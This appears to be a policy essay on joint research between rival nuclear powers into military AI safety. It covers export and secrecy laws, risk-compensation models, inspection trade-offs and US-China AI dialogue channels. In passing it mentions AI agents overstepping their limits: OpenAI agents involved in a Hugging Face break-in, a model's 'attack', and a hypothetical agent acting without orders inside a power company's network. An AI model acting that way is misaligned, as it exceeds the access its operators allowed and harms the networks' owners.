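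An individual scientist has no such power. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section, anyone who passes on such data intending to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for any foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years for someone who only has reason to believe the data will be used that way. An American who told Russian colleagues about a fault so that they could repair their own warning system would presumably intend an advantage for Russia, even if the repair also made the United States safer. The *Disclosure of Restricted Data* section makes it an offence for officials, service members and contractors to knowingly pass such data to an unauthorised person, whatever their purpose.

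### When a conversation counts as an export

Most AI research involves no nuclear secrets, but it may still come under export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. Under BIS's *Export* rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* rule covers spoken and written exchanges and visual inspection that reveals the technology. For example, letting a Chinese visitor read controlled source code on a colleague's screen in California counts as an export to China.

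The visitor's host can apply to BIS for a licence. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports* page, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with certain protected status, so a Chinese citizen with a green card could read the same code without a licence.

US export controls leave a lot of room for open science. BIS's fundamental research rule exempts technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS confirms that the exemption also covers collaboration with organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign bodies that Americans often need a licence to supply. These rules would not stop an American professor from studying false alarms with a Chinese laboratory on the list, using invented data.

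According to Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, the exemption applies only if the researchers intend to publish, do not need a sponsor's or the government's approval to do so, and have not agreed to exclude people from the team because of their citizenship. Having military engineers approve each test case before it goes abroad is an obvious precaution, but researchers who agree to it have accepted a limit on publication, and the exemption may not apply until the engineers clear the work. The exemption also does not cover controlled technology that somebody brings into the project from outside. The safest design is therefore to make everything public from the start, including the simulator.

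Stricter rules apply to military technology. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense article* section excludes general descriptions of a system, but the next section counts assistance and training for foreigners as a "defense service". According to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, the training can be purely spoken. An American engineer who taught Chinese officers to test a military warning model would probably be providing a defense service, even without bringing any documents.

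The State Department grants the licences, but its policy is to refuse them for some countries. The 2022 edition of its *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from certain countries* lists China, North Korea and Russia, with a possible exception for government space cooperation with Russia. India, Pakistan and Israel are not on the list, so the department would consider applications for them in the ordinary way.

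For listed countries, even a detailed proposal to provide a military service needs the department's approval, and anyone who learns of such a proposal must report it. Scientists could therefore break the law while still discussing whether to work together. Some exemptions remain for transfers by or for the US government, which is a reason to have a government department sponsor any project close to military technology. The Russian exception for space also shows that the US government can allow technical exchange with a rival in one field while refusing nearly everything else.

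### The limits on American contacts with China's military

American officers face a further barrier to working with China. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China* says Congress limited military contacts after it became clear that China had obtained American nuclear weapons technology by espionage, a central subject of the Cox Report. Section 1201 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999) forbids the secretary of defense to authorise any contact between the armed forces and the People's Liberation Army that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects. These include nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, military space operations, joint warfighting experiments and access to a Defense Department laboratory. Any useful project on missile warning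 would probably involve at least one of them.

The section lets the secretary authorise a conversation about these subjects if it creates no security risk, and a seminar on published doctrine might qualify. But it contains no waiver for contacts whose benefits outweigh a real risk, so Congress would have to change the law to allow them. The secretary must also certify each year whether any contact broke the rule, and report what the two sides discussed and which questions the Chinese asked. An officer planning a frank technical meeting would therefore know that Congress might read about it.

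Search-and-rescue and humanitarian exercises are exempt, so the two armed forces could use them to test software that searches satellite images for collapsed buildings after an earthquake. This software would raise many of the same questions as military software, such as how well a model works in conditions unlike any in its training data and whether tired staff notice its mistakes.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021) reports that joint exercises have been limited to subjects such as disaster relief and counter-piracy. Military contacts of all kinds fell from 41 in 2014 to no more than 20 a year during Donald Trump's first term. American law is only part of the reason. Chinese officials also resist openness, arguing that the weaker force has more to lose from it. Zhou (2015), of China's Academy of Military Science, wrote that the law had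 done more lasting damage to relations between the two armed forces than anything else.

Section 1201 covers only contacts between the two armed forces. It applies to the officers who operate American warning systems, but not to universities, companies or diplomats.

### China's secrecy and data laws

Chinese scientists have to consider several overlapping laws. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, protects information about defence, the armed forces, and some science and technology. The revision added rules for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. Agencies may give state secrets to foreigners only under state rules. When it is unclear whether something is secret, the national or provincial secrecy authorities decide. Illegally passing state secrets abroad can bring life imprisonment, or death in the most serious cases.

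Since July 2023, China's Counter-Espionage Law has defined espionage to include illegally obtaining or providing documents and data "related to national security and interests", even if they are not state secrets. The phrase is so broad that a scientist cannot easily tell in advance whether it covers an unclassified dataset. China has no simple equivalent of the American exemption for research intended for publication, so a cautious Chinese university would probably want approval from higher authorities before its staff discussed military AI with Americans.

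China's Data Security Law of 2021 governs data more generally. Organisations that want to send "important data" abroad need a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In March 2024 the regulator exempted academic cooperation data that contains no personal information or important data. Invented satellite scenes should usually be exempt. The law leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, so real warning data could hardly leave China without approval from the top leadership.

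### Treason trials in Russia

Russia's government can also approve the transfer of state secrets to another country, under a 1993 law, after an expert commission has reviewed it. But the treason article of the criminal code also covers "other assistance" to a foreign state or organisation in activity against Russia's security, so prosecutors do not have to show that a scientist revealed anything classified. The maximum sentence for treason has been life imprisonment since April 2023.

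Foreign contacts have become risky for scientists in Russia. Between 2022 and 2023 the security service arrested three specialists in high-speed flight from one institute in Novosibirsk. A court sentenced one of them, Anatoly Maslov, to 14 years in May 2024 and another, the institute's director Alexander Shiplyuk, to 15 years that September. Their colleagues had protested in an open letter that the institute had repeatedly checked the scientists' papers and talks for restricted information. In 2022 the security service also arrested Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist from the same city who had lectured to Chinese students. He had advanced cancer and died within days.

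The courts tried the Novosibirsk scientists in secret, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence. If the colleagues' account is right, an institute's permission does not protect a scientist if the security service later disagrees with it. Russia considers China a friendly country, and contact with Americans would look worse. Russian participants in joint research would need written approval from the government itself, and even then some might sensibly refuse to take part.

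The United States has also prosecuted scientists over ties to a rival. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, with concealing links to China in 2021, under a Justice Department programme called the China Initiative. They dropped the case a year later, and the department ended the programme in 2022. Chen faced far lighter penalties than scientists prosecuted in Russia, but such cases may still deter others from working with Chinese co-authors.

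### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the P5 from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping states outside the P5 make, acquire or control them. The ban on help covers India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, even though they have nuclear weapons.

Work among the P5 on false alarms should be lawful, since nobody would transfer a weapon. It is less clear whether work with India or Pakistan would be. A shared test for image classifiers would not help either country make a weapon, but advice on connecting a warning model to a particular missile force might, because it could make that force easier to use.

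No official or international body can license an exception. Each government interprets the article for itself, and other members can object. A cautious government may read it strictly, as the United States did when it refused to help China with weapon locks. A project that includes all nine nuclear-armed states would do best to use only public models and civilian data.

### Models that governments do not own

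In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such contracts usually give a government the right to use a model, but not ownership of its weights or training data. Federal employees must also protect what companies tell them in confidence. Under the Trade Secrets Act, those who reveal it without legal authority can lose their jobs and spend up to a year in prison.

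The company can agree to disclosure, which gives it a veto over research that two governments may want. It may have good reasons to refuse, since disclosure could show competitors how it trains and tests its models and help thieves learn how it guards them.

When an armed force uses secret data to adapt a commercial model, the company cannot see the data, and the armed force may not know how the company trained the original. If the adapted system fails, each might know only part of the reason, and neither could legally give a foreign laboratory the full explanation. They could instead try to reproduce the fault in a public model and share that result.

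Researchers from a rival country may also be unable to use the model at all. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they operate. A joint experiment that depends on a company's continued permission could end as soon as the company or its government changed the terms. A downloadable model is more dependable because the researchers keep their copies.

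### The dispute over copying

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among the six, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. China called the accusation "groundless".

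The dispute makes ordinary testing in joint research look suspicious. A safety tester sends a model thousands of questions and records the answers, which is also how someone would copy it. Intention is hard to prove from the outside, and a dataset collected for a safety test could later be used to train a competitor. Testers can reduce this risk by recording only scores, but then they won't have the full logs, which allied institutes needed to find out why their results differed. The owner of a proprietary model could keep the full logs and let a small group inspect them on its premises.

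Much of the research would require the companies in this dispute, but The Straits Times reports that the American and Chinese plans for an AI alert system do not include the private sector. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects companies on both sides to keep seeking an advantage whatever the governments agree to.

Perry World House is more hopeful. It accepts that companies' involvement could make agreements less certain and shorter-lived, but thinks people often overstate such obstacles, partly because some testing practices for commercial AI are already public. It also argues that rapid progress in AI matters less than it seems, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology.

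This is a good answer for methods. Companies have sometimes been more open about failures too. Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack, while the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike was still unpublished when officials described it to the press. But a company's public tests cover the model it sells. Once an armed force has retrained that model on secret data and connected it to its own sensors, those results may no longer apply, and the results of any new tests will be classified.

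## Whether a state gains by making a rival's AI safer

Even if the lawyers and the companies approved a joint project, a government might refuse it, because a method that stops a rival's military AI from failing also makes that AI more useful in war. Imbrie and Kania raised this objection to their own proposal, warning that competitors could deploy military systems "more quickly and effectively". An armed force that does not trust its target-recognition software will keep it out of combat, and research that fixes the fault removes the reason to keep it out.

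But as SIPRI argued, a rival's unreliable system could start a war. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the early-warning system China is developing, which could let China launch its nuclear missiles before an incoming attack destroyed them. Such a system might mistake an American missile test for an attack, and the United States would then suffer from a fault in Chinese software.

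### When safer systems lead to more systems

A simple model shows how the two dangers compare. Suppose a rival has N military AI systems, each with the same small chance p of causing a serious accident in a year, so that the expected number of accidents is N × p. A shared method then cuts each system's risk by a fraction s. The rival trusts its systems more and deploys k times as many. The expected number of accidents is now kN × (1 − s)p, which is the old number multiplied by

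k(1 − s).

Sharing the method lowers the total risk only if k(1 − s) is below 1, where s is the fraction of each system's risk that the method removes and k is the number of systems the rival deploys with the method divided by the number it would deploy without it. If the method halves each system's risk and the rival deploys 1.5 times as many systems, the total risk falls by a quarter. If the rival deploys 2.5 times as many, it rises by a quarter.

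| Cut in each system's risk | Total risk with 1.5 times as many systems | With 2.5 times as many | With 5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Up 12.5% | Up 87.5% | Up 275% |
| 50% | Down 25% | Up 25% | Up 150% |
| 90% | Down 85% | Down 75% | Down 50% |

The number k can also represent a change in what the software is used for. If a rival moves the same software from sorting supply requests to sorting missile warnings, it has no more systems than before, but each mistake is far more dangerous.

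Sharing a safety method can also harm a state by making its rival stronger, even if accidents become rarer. Suppose the rival's systems have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a war by accident. With s at 50% and k at 1.5, sharing the method removes a quarter of that risk, or 1 in 4,000 a year. But if better weapons make the rival bolder, and the yearly chance of a deliberate war rises by more than 1 in 4,000, the state that shared the method has made itself less safe. It may also lose bargaining power in disputes short of war. No government can estimate such small probabilities with any confidence, so officials can disagree in good faith about the same project.

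Nobody has measured k for any armed force either. Imbrie and Kania left open how much each country's concern about safety affects what it deploys, and called for more analysis. If an armed force is holding a system back because it is unreliable, a repair could raise k sharply. If it is deploying the system anyway, k will stay close to 1 and the repair is almost pure gain. Sharing is therefore riskier with a careful rival than with a reckless one, though careful governments are easier to work with.

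Deployment depends on more than reliability. Armed forces also take years to absorb new technology, as Perry World House points out, so k would probably rise slowly. The rival might also discover the method without help. If it would have done so in two years, sharing brings both the benefit and the drawback forward by two years and changes little after that.

### A race in which safety research backfires

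In the simple model k is an assumption, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) the states decide what to deploy. Two states race to be the first to use a new military technology successfully. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every round. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Using the more capable version improves its odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both. A state that reaches the highest level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

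The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and each state's is −1 if there is a disaster. Here e is between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the two states. A disaster is therefore always worse than losing, as it would be for a government that would rather see its rival dominate the world than have a nuclear war.

In one example, e is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead. If a state's most capable version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and both deploy only the weaker version if the trailing state catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most capable version they have.

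With the example's other settings, the race has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster when the most capable version carries a 22% risk. If research cuts that risk to 15%, the chance of disaster rises to about 16%, because the states stop holding back. Cutting the risk to 5% brings the chance of disaster down to about 5%, still slightly higher than at the start. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until these can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

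The case for sharing safety research can be stronger between bitter rivals than between friendlier ones, although more enmity never makes the race itself safer. Bitter rivals may already be deploying their most dangerous technology, so making it safer reduces the risk directly. Friendlier rivals are more cautious, and a modest safety improvement may be just enough to tempt them to deploy technology they would otherwise hold back.

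*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a close race can be less dangerous than an uneven one. A hostile state that is behind but still able to win will cut corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the state is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have a real chance of winning, it is more cautious, and the risk rises as it catches up. This finding and the one about safety research also hold with more than two states, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

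The model fits autonomous weapons better than missile warning. Armed forces have so far held back from deploying fully autonomous weapons partly because they fear terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade them to go ahead. But no state wins a race by being the first to install an AI warning system, and a false alarm remains possible every year that the system is in use. The states in the model also know how dangerous each version of a system is, whereas SIPRI's proposal was partly a response to the fear that a government would deploy a system without knowing this. Research that showed such a government how often its system failed could make it deploy less.

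While a state waits to share its findings, a rival may deploy the faulty system. American researchers who agreed to hold back their results might also lose the export exemption for work they intend to publish.

A leading state could instead ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the state that is behind agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Sharing knowledge can work where payments would fail, because it keeps the weaker state close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. The bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring, but when the rewards of winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two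 states is neither too small nor too large.

With military AI, a state might offer test methods in return for a promise to keep learned models out of launch systems. That would keep k low, but it would turn a research project into an arms control negotiation, which is much slower.

### Why openness can be dangerous

A state that shared a safety method would want to know whether its rival had used it to prevent accidents or to deploy more weapons. The state would have to see the rival's systems to find out, and the rival has good reasons to refuse.

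Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a model to explain the problem. One state promises not to arm, and another checks. The checks must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or to build weapons that exploit the weaknesses it has found. Suppose inspectors need access to 60% of a state's military sites to catch cheating, but the state can safely open only 40%. No agreement can then satisfy both sides, even if both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off the two states in their model could always reach a deal, because the one that might arm could allow more inspection until its rival was satisfied.

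Iraq suffered badly from this trade-off. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that hid the weapons programmes, which also ran his personal security. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

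In other cases, negotiators reduced the danger by limiting what inspectors could see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that each side could inspect any missile site on the other's territory at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for narrower inspections, with detectors designed not to reveal the details of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership had concluded that its armed forces were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. For the same reason, officials in any country may exaggerate how much a joint project would reveal.

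War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* applies the argument to monitoring the computers that train advanced AI. An inspector confirming the size of a training run might also learn which data centres do military work, where the country is short of equipment and how quickly it could expand. Better AI would make such inferences easier, including from records the inspector collected years earlier. The article notes that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

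Joint research needs much less openness than such a treaty. Two laboratories that study data poisoning in a public model only have to check each other's experiments. The trade-off returns when a government wants to know what its rival did with the results. A state that wants proof of this will probably have to give up the project. It therefore makes sense to choose projects that would still be worth doing if the rival used the results in the way the state would least welcome.

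### Why a weaker nuclear power may value secrecy more

Britain opposed intrusive arms inspections between the world wars because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. A minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had also promised to help defend France against Germany, and the French would have stopped believing the promise if they had seen the stocks.

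A state with a small nuclear force has even more reason to hide it. If one state had 400 missile launchers and another had 20, an enemy that learned enough to destroy 95% of either force in a surprise attack would leave the first state with 20 launchers and the second with only one. If secrecy meant that the enemy could find only half the launchers, the second state would keep ten. That state may therefore need secrecy to make a credible threat to strike back.

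The same reasoning applies to the quality of a warning system. A government with few satellites wants its enemies to believe that it would see an attack coming, so it will be reluctant to admit that its software often raises false alarms or misses launches. But such a state also has the fewest ways to cross-check an alarm, and may need help the most. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections harm a closed state more than an open one, because less about it is already public. By that reasoning, North Korea would be the hardest of the nine nuclear-armed states to involve, although experts at SIPRI's workshops repeatedly named it when discussing weak precautions.

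Published methods partly solve this problem, because a weaker state can apply them in private. A project that required each state to describe its own failures would probably lose the states with the worst failures.

### Why governments wait

Secrecy also delays cooperation by hiding how fast rivals are catching up. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper revised in May 2026, Canfil (2019) asks why states usually negotiate over existing weapons rather than ones that could soon be built. Canfil argues that a leading state keeps its technology secret to prevent copying, while its rivals hide their own progress, so the leader tends to overlook them until they have nearly caught up. By then the technology is emerging or in use, and the leader is in a competition it can't win. Early limits appeal mainly to a leader that suspects its advantage will be brief. Canfil supports the argument with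 a formal model, case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and data on early agreements since 1850.

Perry World House, which cites Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*, adds that states like to keep their options open while they are still adopting a technology. Both explanations apply more to rules than to research. A government that does not yet know what it wants from military AI has good reason to avoid a binding limit, but much less reason to avoid learning how the technology fails. But secrecy can also delay research, since a leading state that thinks its rivals are far behind will see little benefit in working with them.

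### What Washington and Beijing suspect

CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* observes that armed forces tend to assume the worst about each other's intentions and abilities. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, find that both governments fear restraint would give the other an advantage.

American sceptics worry first about espionage, and the loss of information about the W-88 warhead shows that the worry has some basis. They also worry about giving up a lead. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) stress how much AI could add to a state's power. They are arguing against arms control, but anyone they persuade will also ask why the United States should help a rival's AI work better.

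Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, set out further objections in September 2026. China may want long talks that produce nothing, because delay suits it. It may also mean something different by "safety", such as protecting its own industry from foreign threats. Critics point to its copying of American models and to the short life of a 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. That agreement depended on judging why a government had stolen something, and neither side trusted the other's judgment.

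Chinese suspicions start from American policy. In 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, partly to stop the Chinese armed forces from using them to develop new weapons. Chinese state media now accuse Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Some proposals from safety advocates strengthen that impression. Kimmel describes one, Plan A, in which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. A pause favours whoever is ahead when it starts, and Kimmel thinks Beijing may see such a deal as a covert way to contain China. He adds that China seems to want nuclear parity before it negotiates limits on nuclear weapons, and he sees the same pattern in AI.

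Joint research can ease some of these fears. It requires no state to slow down, declare its computing power or accept a limit, so it is a poor tool for containment. The United States could make this more convincing to China by running every shared test on American models too and by letting Chinese scientists choose half of the problems. It could also keep its chip controls, since a study of false alarms with a small public model does not require advanced chips. Kimmel likewise suggests leaving export controls to the economic talks. Stalling is easier to notice in a project with a fixed date and a published result than in a discussion of principles.

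The objection about espionage is harder to answer. Using public models and invented data leaves few secrets to steal, but scientists still learn from one another how to organise research and which problems matter, as China's weapons scientists did on their visits to American laboratories. No project design can prevent this, so a government has to decide whether the work is worth letting the other side learn these things.

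IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control") argues that distrust and a lack of political will are bigger obstacles to controlling military AI than the technology. Governments could in theory have set up independent laboratories long ago to assess cybersecurity weaknesses, but the great powers distrusted one another and wanted different things. A shared laboratory for military AI would face the same difficulty. Small projects that either side can leave without much loss seem more realistic.

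### Which problems are worth sharing

Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate 12 topics for an American-Chinese dialogue on AI safety. One group had taken part in official talks between the two countries, and the other was involved in unofficial ones. The official group thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Ratings for joint research might well be lower, because the poll asked about talks between governments, which are easier to arrange than joint experiments.

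Both of the veterans' topics also look reasonable when judged by k and s. Repairing open-source software protects everyone who uses it, and a state mainly gives up the chance to exploit those flaws itself. Preventing false alarms is worth even more, because when a rival wrongly believes a state is attacking, that state is the one that suffers. A better warning system does little to help the rival win a conventional war. It does make a surprise attack on the rival harder, but a state should have little wish to keep that option.

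The least defensible projects are those that would fix a flaw in a rival's AI that protects the state's own forces. For example, a state may use decoys to hide its mobile missile launchers from a rival's image-analysis software. Making this software reliable would help the rival find the launchers, and a state that feared losing its missiles might launch them early in a crisis. Making a rival's attack drones or AI hacking agents more dependable is nearly as hard to justify, even though it might prevent some accidents.

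Much of the most interesting research falls between these cases. A general fix for distribution shift, for example, would improve both a missile-warning model and a launcher-finding model. States can limit the damage by sharing methods for finding faults before they share methods for fixing them. A rival that discovers how often its software fails has a reason to deploy less of it, which pushes k below 1. This effect is not guaranteed, because a rival whose software passes a hard test will use it with more confidence.

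Even work on reducing false alarms could raise the risk of a mistaken launch. A government that trusted its warning system more might put its missiles on alert, ready to launch before enemy warheads landed. If that change made each false alarm five times as likely to end in a launch, k would be 5, and the shared method would have to cut false alarms by more than 80% to reduce the total risk. Scientists who share such a method should therefore publish the remaining false-alarm rate as well as the improvement, so that nobody assumes the better system can safely trigger a launch.

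## The official and expert channels through which work could start

A government that considers a joint project worth the risk still needs a channel for proposing it to its rival. Existing channels allow people to exchange views, or one government to warn or reassure another about a particular event. Joint research would require more than this, because the two sides would have to work together on a question that neither can answer yet.

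No rival nuclear-armed states are publicly known to have done joint research on military AI, but allies have. In April 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia tested a group of uncrewed vehicles together in England, exchanged AI models and retrained some of them during the trial. They wanted the vehicles to find and track military targets, so the trial was more about fighting power than safety.

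### American-Chinese talks on AI

The United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a senior diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

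Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently, but they created no group to work out what either statement required.

The present talks grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place during a round of economic consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those consultations, chaired the dialogue. Days later, Xi and President Trump agreed at the White House to establish a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Washington calls the regular talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, using the Trump administration's name for AI. Lonergan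 treats the agreement as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control, because it has no means of enforcement or verification.

At first it was unclear who was in charge on the Chinese side. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the question to "the department in charge", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the US-China AI dialogue hold its first meeting?"). The foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, but UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue begins") says that preparations for the next round were going through the economic talks.

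Bessent and He meet often and can take a proposal straight to their presidents. But neither man's office runs a missile-warning system, so they would have to bring in specialists. A trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks. On 16 November the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China threatened to retaliate. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

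### The promise to exchange testing practices

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. His remarks, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), are the closest either government has publicly come to SIPRI's proposal. However, he described an exchange of methods rather than a joint experiment, and he seems to have had commercial models in mind, since armed forces do not "release" theirs.

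Pre-release testing also has support outside government. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?", Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the United States and China should now discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

The exchange could become research if testers in both countries ran the same procedure on the same public model and compared logs, as the allied institutes did. The United States could work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department and tests models, and China through the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions formed in 2025.

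### The Shenzhen meeting and the missing November exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on military AI.

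The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing that agreement in two ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version could cover an air-defence battery choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. The Minab school strike would probably have met the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, so the difference is hard to resolve.

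Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. The two countries could write such scenarios together with little risk, because they can invent the forces involved.

The presidents had promised an exchange between officials in November, separate from their own conversation. UDN reported, without naming a source, that the officials would meet on 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin still described the exchange as due that month. No public account of a meeting had appeared by 5 December. It may have taken place quietly or been postponed, and nobody outside the two governments can say whether they have exchanged any testing practices.

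The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, but at a press conference after Shenzhen he said the two countries could establish safeguards together. He also said there that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Officials could therefore cite Trump either for or against a joint experiment.

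### What the incident channel could carry

The incident channel is meant for use when a government sees something alarming and does not know whether its rival ordered it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who will staff each end. A treasury official could explain a market crash but would probably not know what a military AI agent was doing.

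A promise that the other side can check would be more useful than a simple denial. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in a power company's network and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Washington replies that the agent is acting without orders and promises to stop it within an hour. Assume that a government that was telling the truth could keep this promise nine times out of ten, while an attacker would abandon the operation only three times out of ten.

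If the agent stops, an accident becomes three times as likely as an attack, so China should put the chance of an accident at

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

If the agent does not stop, the chance of an accident falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5%.

The numbers are invented, and an attacker that already had what it wanted could stop without losing anything. But the second result shows how an honest government could make matters worse by promising what it cannot do. OpenAI took nine days just to learn that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so an hour may be very optimistic.

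The two countries could research this problem together. Each could release agents into a closed network of ordinary commercial software, and the other could report suspicious activity through a copy of the channel. They would measure how long the owner takes to recognise an agent as its own and stop it, and how often the owner wrongly denies that an agent belongs to it. Officials would then know what they could safely promise in a real incident.

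### Talks between the two armed forces

American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 as a working group on crisis communication and prevention. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report, says Cynthia Karras, a Pentagon official responsible for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the two sides. The officials discussed how to exchange information promptly during a crisis. The Pentagon announced no specific agreement, and UA.News does not mention AI among the subjects. The two governments had said in September that they would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication.

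These officials deal more directly with the military problem than the trade negotiators do, but they have less freedom to discuss it because of Section 1201, the American law on contacts with China's military. They could still agree on how to label an AI incident in a message, or rehearse an incident using fictional forces. A civilian laboratory would be a better place for a joint experiment, and the working group could help choose the scenario.

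Military contacts are also easy to cut off. China suspended several in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore them in November 2023, but contact remained limited. In February 2023, Chinese officials had refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by The Straits Times, explains that Chinese officials wait for the top leadership to decide on a response, which can take days. A faster telephone line would not shorten that wait, but rules agreed in advance might let a duty officer confirm that a message had arrived and that someone was investigating.

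Arms control talks between diplomats would also be a natural place to raise the subject. The United States and China held a round in November 2023, the first in years, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Research that depends on one of these channels should therefore be able to continue for a while if that channel closes. Two universities could keep working, for example, if they already had their data and an agreed method.

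### The P5 and the three-power declaration

The P5 have met since 2009 in talks known as the P5 process. Officials from the five foreign ministries, sometimes with military and technical experts, discuss nuclear doctrine, terminology and ways to reduce risk. In 2015 they published a glossary of nuclear terms produced by a working group led by China. In January 2022 their leaders jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the process has since continued mostly at a lower level.

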